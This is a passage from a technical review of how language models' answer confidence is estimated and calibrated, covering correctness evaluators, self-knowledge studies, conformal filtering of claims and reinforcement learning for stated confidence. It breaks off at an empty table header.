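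Rescaling can fix that kind of error. Xiao and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from scores to observed accuracy on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, which lowered ECE to 0.031. Rescaling couldn't have fixed APRICOT's scores in its transfer test, because their ranking of the answers got much worse.

Training on MMLU and TriviaQA together raised AUROC slightly on each, but didn't always improve calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers, ECE was higher after joint training (0.046) than after training on trivia alone (0.029). Both datasets mostly test factual knowledge, so these results are little evidence of how well training would transfer from trivia to, for instance, database queries.

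### What the evaluator relies on

To find out what the scores depend on, Xiao and colleagues trained versions that received less information. One saw only the question, and another saw the question and the letter of the chosen option. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU:

| Evaluator's input | Single-model evaluator | GCM |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
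| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone accounts for about 70% of the GCM's improvement over chance. An evaluator given only the question can learn which subjects and kinds of question the target model tends to get wrong, as P(IK) does. The letter of the chosen option adds 0.071, because an evaluator with some knowledge of the subject can compare that option with the one it would choose.

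The full response adds another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But the responses also contain explanations and calculations, so the evaluator may be detecting faulty steps as well as hesitant wording. Removing the hedges while keeping the reasoning would separate these two effects.

The answer letter raised the GCM's accuracy at predicting correctness by seven percentage points and the single-model evaluator's by four. The training data may explain the difference. With one target model, each question appears with one answer and one label, so an evaluator can reduce its loss a good deal by learning which questions are hard. With eight models, the same question often appears with both right and wrong answers, so the evaluator has to use the answer to tell them apart. APRICOT's training targets,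 by contrast, are the same for right and wrong answers in a cluster.

The target model's name matters less. Removing it from the GCM's prompt lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. This test used the letter-only version so that the evaluator couldn't recognise a model by its writing style. Most of what the GCM learned seems to apply to language models in general, which would explain why it worked on Phi-3-mini.

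### Does a model judge itself better?

A model might have information about its own answers that no other model can get from the text, such as how firmly it has memorized a fact. To test this, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, so LoRA should work similarly on both.

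If the judge can see the answer, the comparison isn't fair. Qwen answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen can more often recognise a wrong answer simply because it can produce the right one. That ability is much less useful when the answer is hidden, because Qwen being able to name Canberra as the capital of Australia doesn't show whether Llama can too. Each judge then has to rely on what it has learned about the target's record, plus any private information it has if the target is itself.

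| Target | Judge | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

When the judges could see the answer, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did. When they couldn't, their accuracies were nearly equal, which Xiao and colleagues take as evidence against self-knowledge. But a judge that always predicted "correct" would be about 83.5% accurate on Qwen's answers and 78.3% on Llama's, so these accuracies are weak evidence either way. By AUROC, which is more informative, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Qwen's answers were correct, but Llama had no advantage in predicting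 its own.

A more sensitive comparison is between the average of the two self-judgements and the average of the two cross-judgements. Each model appears once as judge and once as target in both averages, so differences in general ability cancel out. Self-judgement averages slightly higher without the answer (0.755 against 0.743 for cross-judgement) but lower with it (0.813 against 0.830). Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B show the same pattern, with self-judgement at 0.729 and cross-judgement at 0.720 without the answer, and 0.783 and 0.797 with it. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but together they fit the idea that a model is slightly better at predicting its own success, and loses this advantage after answering because it tends to judge its own mistakes correct.

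Larger tests of judging support the second half of that idea. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models solve problems and then judge solutions as correct or incorrect, without fine-tuning them for the task. They measured a judge's benefit as "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the wrong ones, the accepted solutions are 84% accurate and the gain is 14 percentage points.

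Gains were largest when the solver and judge came from different model families and smallest when a model judged itself. Models that solved more problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions, but slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families. Some recent models may also have had less to gain from a second check because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

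### How agreement between models can hide self-knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like Xiao and colleagues' can miss self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and each alone is right on another 10. A judge that knows exactly which questions B gets right, and nothing about A, would still predict A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, so private information about B would look like public information about A.

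Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters produced while processing a question. Each probe predicted whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

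The researchers then tested the same probes on only the questions where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, probes on the target's own hidden states now beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score. When the test included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. It first appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is where one would expect the model to be retrieving facts. On mathematics, the target's own hidden states gave no advantage at any layer.

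This test may exaggerate the size of the effect. In the example above, the judge that used only B's correctness had an AUROC of 0.76 on all 100 questions. On the 20 where the models disagree, A is right whenever B is wrong, so the judge's AUROC is zero. Any information about B in B's hidden states therefore lowers the outside probe's score on these questions. That can't explain the whole result, since the effect requires hidden states to contain information about their own model, and the same procedure showed no effect on mathematics. Models most likely have a little private information about which facts they will recall. These probes use only the question, so the test doesn't show how much private information remains once an evaluator can read the answer.

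### Predicting behaviour is a different task

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without writing the answers first. They then trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. General ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other did. More training examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

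A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers. Without training on questions about its new behaviour, the fine-tuned model predicted that behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and reads the requested feature from it. This would also explain why the models failed on long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

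Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a smaller self-advantage in explanations. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

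The "normalized simulatability gain" is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest possible increase, so explanations that raise accuracy from 80% to 86% give a gain of 0.06/0.20 = 30%. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations by models from other families that had given the same verdict. Across five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a good explanation, regardless of which model wrote it.

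These findings can hold even if a model is no better than other models at judging whether its answers are correct. A model's answer depends only on the model and its input, so the model can predict it by simulating itself, but whether the answer is correct also depends on the facts. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can correctly predict that its answer will begin with "S" without getting any hint that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. Likewise, an explanation that reveals how much weight a model puts on a patient's age helps predict its next verdict, whether or not that weight is medically sound.

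In two-stage scoring, the evaluator also receives the finished answer, so being able to predict that answer gives no advantage. The target model can still benefit from internal signals, unavailable to other evaluators, of how firmly it recalled a fact, but a stronger evaluator may benefit more from having learned the fact.

Researchers also dispute the evidence on behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no self-advantage after accounting for how similar the compared models were. On this view, a model predicts itself well because it resembles itself more than any other model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't count it as proof that they are aware of their own processing.

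Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found no consistent self-advantage even for behaviour. They trained models to estimate how likely a change to a prompt was to change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed a self-advantage when compared with each other. Current commercial models also make plain mistakes on such questions. In one example, adding a misleading sentence to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, but the model predicted no change.

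### When the target model knows more than the evaluator

If the evaluator's knowledge matters more than self-knowledge, a weak evaluator should struggle with a strong target. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 models that judged one another's solutions without extra training. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

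A judge this lenient is of little use as a filter. If a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts all its right answers and rejects 17% of its wrong ones, the accepted answers are 91.6% accurate. Using a better judge didn't always help. On the hardest problems and with the strongest solvers, GPT-4o improved accuracy hardly more than Qwen2.5 7B did. Judges also rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, often because they compared them with a wrong answer they had generated themselves.

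The GCM shows a milder version of this decline. The table gives its AUROC for different target models, with a version trained on each dataset:

| Target model | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.894 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.844 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.849 | 0.819 |

The GCM has only 8 billion parameters, but its AUROC on Qwen2.5-72B's exam answers was 0.840, about the same as the 0.838 that Qwen2.5-72B achieved when fine-tuned to judge itself. On Llama 3 70B's answers, the GCM reached 0.849, well above the 0.788 that Llama achieved on its own answers but below the 0.875 of the larger Qwen judge. Training on many models' answers can therefore make up for some of the difference in size.

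Xiao and colleagues argue that when a correctness model can't determine whether an answer is right, it can still use what it has learned about which kinds of questions models get wrong. The AUROC of 0.781 for their question-only GCM supports this. But like P(IK), such an evaluator can only identify difficult questions, not wrong answers. It also depends on graded answers to similar questions, which are hardest to obtain where the target model is more accurate than the people and models available to grade it. The GCM has not been tested on leading commercial systems.

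## Scoring long answers claim by claim

All the evaluators described so far give one score to a whole answer. That suits a short factual question, but a biography may contain 20 claims, 17 of them right. The biography is labeled 0 if every claim must be right and 1 if only most must be, and neither label identifies the three wrong claims. Requiring every claim to be right also makes high confidence rare. If each of 20 claims independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. One-pass methods such as GrACE, which gives one score per response, have the same problem.

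### Splitting, scoring and checking

In claim-level methods, a language model splits a long answer into short statements that a reader could check separately, and an evaluator scores each one as its own answer. A grader compares the claims with a source such as Wikipedia to produce correctness labels for calibration and testing. For new answers, the system uses the scores to decide which claims to keep, flag or remove.

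Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, used an early version of this procedure to measure calibration on whole paragraphs. It had four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims from a generated paragraph.
2. GPT-3.5 found the passage behind each claim. Because it sometimes reworded the passage, the researchers matched its output to the sentence with the longest string of text in common.
3. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in the matched text became the claim's confidence.
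4. GPT-4 judged whether retrieved Wikipedia passages supported the claim.

The second step, matching each claim to a sentence in the answer, is needed because an extracted claim is a new sentence, and the target model never assigned probabilities to its words. But claims matched to the same sentence get the same confidence. If a sentence gives both a birthplace and a birth year, the two claims get equal scores even when only the year is wrong. An evaluator that takes each claim as input avoids this problem.

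### Conformal filtering

Filtering claims by score requires a threshold, which the scores alone don't determine. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns arbitrary scores into decisions with a known error rate. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method aims to return text with no false claims at least 1 − α of the time.

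The developer first collects n calibration answers and labels each of their claims as true or false. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would leave no false claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that keeps only claims scoring above the threshold. Under this rule, an answer's threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Suppose an answer has true claims at 0.95, 0.84 and 0.66 and false ones at 0.78 and 0.30. Its threshold is 0.78, which removes both false claims but also the true one at 0.66.

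The developer then sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose ten calibration answers have the thresholds 0, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.92. (The first answer had no false claims.) With α = 0.2, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the filter uses 0.78. If a new answer has claims that score 0.97, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.52, the filter keeps the first three.

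The n + 1 corrects for the finite sample. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but nobody can compute it without labels. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other ten, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the eleven positions in the combined order. The filter succeeds when that position is ninth or lower, which happens with probability 9/11, or 82%. Taking the eighth of the ten thresholds would succeed only 8/11 of the time, or 73%, which is below the 80% target.

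| Error rate α | Position k | Threshold | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.70 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.78 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.92 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 11 | None: remove everything | 100% |

A 5% error rate would require an eleventh threshold, but ten calibration answers provide only ten, so the filter would have to delete every claim. The filter can keep claims only if the error rate α is at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers, so a 5% error rate requires at least 19 answers.

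### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over new answers from the same source as the calibration answers, and over the random choice of calibration answers. A particular answer may have less than an 80% chance of being free of errors, and a filter can meet the target overall while doing much worse on some topics.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in texts that Gemma 3 12B wrote about eight kinds of subject. With a single threshold for all subjects and a target of 80%, 88% of outputs about films were free of false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks were. The researchers then trained a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt and divided the claim scores by its prediction. This brought films to 80%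 and artworks to 81%. The overall guarantee still held, but it does not extend to each topic.

A developer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so the success rate also depends on which answers happened to be used for calibration. With ten answers and α = 0.2, the long-run success rate of a fixed threshold typically differs from 82% by about 11 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into a calibration half and a test half, and found that the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

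The guarantee also fails when new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller open models. The share of outputs without a false claim could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics. In another test, they replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and that share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored it but left far more outputs empty.

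### Why a poor evaluator deletes more true claims

The argument about eleven positions holds even if the scores are poor. A poor evaluator gives some false claims high scores, which raises the threshold, so the filter removes more true claims to reach the same target.

Suppose every biography has 17 true claims and three false ones, and α is 0.2. A perfect evaluator scores every true claim above every false one, so the filter can meet the target and keep all 17 true claims. If the evaluator instead assigns random scores between 0 and 1, meeting the target requires a threshold τ that exceeds the scores of all three false claims 80% of the time. Since τ³ = 0.8, τ is about 0.93. The filter then keeps about 7% of all claims, or about one of the 17 true ones.

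In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the evaluator scored each claim by how many of five additional GPT-4 answers to the same prompt supported it. GPT-4's stated confidence broke ties. On biographies, filtering raised the share of outputs without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On mathematics, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims.

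Later results are less encouraging. Rubashevskii and colleagues used the best of six scores based on token probabilities, and the single-threshold filter still deleted about 81% of Gemma's true claims at the 80% target. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that look up documents in several rounds before answering. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini:

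| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Outputs with any claims left | Of those, outputs with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

An empty output contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, the 95% filter met its target with a success rate of 96%, but nine in ten outputs were empty. The non-empty outputs were hardly more reliable than those under the 80% filter. On TriviaQA, a stricter target did make the non-empty outputs more reliable.

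Two features of the experiment help explain the losses. The evaluator scored each claim by its similarity to a retrieved document on the question's topic, so a sentence with one wrong date could score almost as high as the correct version. Each test also had only 30 calibration answers. With n = 30 and α = 0.05, k is 30, so the filter uses the highest threshold from the calibration answers, and a single false claim with a high score can make it remove every claim from most later answers.

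In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement did at least as well as larger language models asked for a confidence score. Chen and colleagues say the small model uses more than 100 times less computation, but by their own estimates for an equal number of tokens, it uses about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b.

### Accepting or rejecting whole answers

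Deleting claims can leave a text that no longer does its job. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, use claim scores to choose among complete answers instead. An external model, GPT-4o, rates each claim from 0 to 1 on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct. The answer's score is the product of these ratings:

$$S = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K$$

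If each rating were the true probability that its claim is right given that the earlier claims are right, S would be the probability that the whole answer is right. Real ratings aren't that accurate, so the method calibrates a threshold for S.

The target model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and the system picks at random among those that pass the threshold and an option to abstain. The abstention option has a weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the remaining 0.9. If a is the share of the 20 that pass and b is the share that pass despite containing a false claim, the risk of returning a false claim is

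$$\text{risk} = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.1 + 0.9\,a}$$

Suppose five of the 20 answers pass and one of the five contains a false claim. The risk is 0.045/0.325 ≈ 0.14, and the chance of abstaining is 0.1/0.325 ≈ 0.31. A stricter threshold can raise the risk to 0.16 if it rejects one of the four correct answers but keeps the one with the false claim. The method therefore assigns each threshold the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which the assigned risks of the n calibration prompts, plus 1 for the unseen prompt, total at most α(n + 1).

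GPT-4o's ratings cluster on a few values, which makes some targets unreachable. If many claims have a rating of exactly 0.90, a filter has to keep all of them or none. Emmenegger and colleagues replace each rating with a random number within 0.01 of it, capped at 0 and 1. The claims rated 0.90 then spread evenly from 0.89 to 0.91, and a threshold of 0.905 keeps about a quarter of them. This lets the method reach intermediate targets, but the choice among equally rated claims is random. The noise also lowers the scores of long answers slightly. A claim rated 1.0 ends up between 0.99 and 1.0, so twenty such claims have an average product of about 0.90. (Mohri and Hashimoto also break ties with random noise, but theirs is smaller.)

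The tests used Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.4 supplied the correctness labels. Each of ten random splits used 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration. Both the new method and claim filtering met their targets. On mathematics, claim filtering very often returned incomplete solutions once the target reached 60%. As the target rose, completed solutions made up a larger share of the answers the new method gave when it did not abstain.

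When GPT-5.4 judged the biographies, it rated the new method's answers higher if abstentions were excluded but lower if they were included, because it rated heavily cut biographies above refusals. The answers the new method returned were also slightly more likely to contain errors. Using token probabilities, much as P(True) does, instead of written ratings made little difference to how useful the method's answers were. The method's main drawbacks are that it needs 20 generations per prompt and has a 10% chance of abstaining even when all 20 answers pass.

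### Errors in splitting, grading and merging

Every step before and after the filter can introduce errors. A claim that combines a correct birthplace with a wrong birth year is false as a whole, so removing it also removes the correct birthplace. Splitting too finely can produce claims like "He won it twice", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and what he won. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid a separate splitter by asking the target model to put one fact in each sentence.

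The guarantee also holds only relative to the grader's labels. If the grader accepts a false claim during calibration, the threshold may be too low. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand after finding extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Rubashevskii and colleagues labelled theirs with GPT-4o and checked 40 of the labels against human judgments. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a true claim false. Such errors make a filter stricter than necessary but don't let more false claims through.

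After filtering, Mohri and Hashimoto have GPT-4 merge the remaining claims into readable prose. The guarantee carries over to the prose only if GPT-4 adds no claims. In one of their examples, the filter removed a wrong step from a calculation, and GPT-4 combined the remaining steps into a new equation despite instructions not to reason further. The equation was correct, but no evaluator had scored it. Showing users the list of claims alongside the prose would let them check for such additions.

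### Claims that depend on one another

Claims in the same answer are often right or wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes may be wrong. Conformal filtering is still valid in this case, because each calibration answer contributes one threshold however its claims are related. But the filter keeps or removes each claim separately, so it can remove a claim that a later one depends on.

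Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example in which ordinary filtering was applied to a solution about points on a line. It deleted a step that calculated the slope but kept the next one, which began "Setting these equal". In their method, GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and a step is kept only if all the steps it depends on are kept. They calibrate the threshold on these connected sets of steps. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% factuality by this stricter standard and kept close to 80% of the claims.

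The connected solutions were also more useful as starting points for another attempt. GPT's error rate on the original problems was 28%. When the researchers asked it to complete solutions filtered at α = 0.05, its error rate was 10% with the dependency graph and 26% with ordinary filtering.

The method depends on a usable graph. GPT-4o struggled to produce one for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which claims indirectly depended on themselves. Facts in a biography rarely follow logically from one another, but readers may need one fact to understand another. For example, if the filter removes the sentence that names the team, readers can't tell which team "She left the team in 2004" refers to.

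## One-pass methods compared with scoring after generation

The simplest one-pass methods only change the prompt. Others train the target model to state its confidence or express it through a special token.

### Asking for an answer and a percentage

Prompting for an answer and a percentage can be used with any model that outputs text, but models that haven't been trained to state their confidence give high numbers for nearly every answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

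Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a model's stated confidence less informative. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, but the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Asking for a confidence may also have made the answers worse. The trained model got 60.4% of the problems right when it only had to answer, compared with 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence.

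### RLCR: rewarding honest confidence

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here z is the correctness label and q is the stated confidence. With q = 0.8, a right answer gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.64. With q = 0.1, a wrong answer gets −0.01.

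A model cannot gain under this reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.36, while a deliberate error gets 0. If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, the expected reward for the 60% answer would be 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the deliberate error would score higher.

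Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. They trained other copies on mathematics. For comparison, they trained two-stage evaluators, a second Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned as a classifier and a linear probe, on the answers of models rewarded only for correctness.

| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
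|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence without RLCR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

For the unfamiliar tasks, the researchers tested the HotpotQA-trained versions on six other question sets. RLCR ranked answers much better than the classifier on these sets, but much worse on mathematics. A short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on tasks outside mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only on correctness.

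RLCR was still far from calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences of mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

### DCPO and the cost in accuracy

RLCR applies one combined reward for accuracy and calibration to all the tokens of a response, so a correct solution gets less reinforcement if its stated confidence is badly chosen. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If the model is usually more confident in its right answers, a training step that improves accuracy also tends to raise confidence, which is already too high. This doesn't contradict the proof behind RLCR, which describes the best possible behaviour and not the training steps that lead to it.

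Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives the two parts of the response separate rewards. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward affects only the confidence tokens. If g is the share of right answers among those sampled for the question, the confidence reward is

$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\,|q - t|, \qquad t = \lambda g + (1-\lambda)z$$

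With λ = 0.5 and six right answers out of eight, the target t is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Using absolute error as the penalty biases the model's confidence. If the model can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, a confidence of 0.875 minimizes its expected penalty, although only 75% of the answers are right. With squared error, the minimum would be at 0.75.

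On the five mathematics sets, DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separate rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. Ma and colleagues also tested a post-generation classifier, whose AUROC was only 0.575, and concluded that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations. But the classifier used token-probability statistics, not hidden states, so its low AUROC is weak evidence against probes.

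Other researchers have since retrained RLCR for their own comparisons, including Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*. They don't agree on how much accuracy it costs:

| Study | Target model | Test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
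| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, five sets | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, eight sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, three sets | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B model from Cohere | Mathematics, one set | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B model from Cohere | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.9% | 42.8% |

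In the CoCal experiments, RLCR's accuracy ended ten points below that of ordinary training, and DCPO's five points below. Accuracy can therefore fall, but it doesn't always. The GPQA result shows that it can fall outside the training domain even when it barely changes on familiar questions. DCPO reduces this risk but can't remove it, because both of its rewards still update the same weights.

### Why stated confidence stays coarse

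Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the outputs that a model sometimes produces. Wang and colleagues express this for confidence values as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states value i, ηᵢ is the logit of that value, uᵢ is its expected reward, and J is the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.4 in the other 1%. The expected Brier rewards are −0.49 and −0.24, so the gradient towards 0.4 is 0.01 × 0.2475 ≈ 0.0025. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.0625, about 25 times as large.

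After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still gave mostly high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question, compute targets like DCPO's, and train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these answers, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning, and raised accuracy by almost two points on both. CalibSFT also improved calibration with the other four reinforcement learning methods they tested.

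Coarse scores are a particular problem for selective prediction. Suppose a model gives 400 answers a confidence of 0.9, its highest score, and 24 of them are wrong. A user who tolerates 5% errors can't accept any of these answers, because their error rate is 6% and their identical scores give no way to pick out the safer ones.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach address this with CARE (cross-question abstention reward estimation), which computes rewards from many answers at once. During training, CARE sorts 384 recent answers to 12 questions by confidence and finds the threshold τ that accepts as many as possible within a chosen error rate. Each answer then earns

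$$R = (2z - 1)\,\text{sign}(q - \tau)\,|q - \tau|^{k}$$

where k controls how much the distance from the threshold matters. With τ = 0.6 and k = 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.09 if it is right and −0.09 if it is wrong. CARE repeats this for several error rates and adds rewards for using varied confidence values.

The table shows the share of answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. All target models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the classifier is a separate two-stage evaluator.

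| Method | Trained on mathematics: mathematics | Trained on mathematics: other tasks | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
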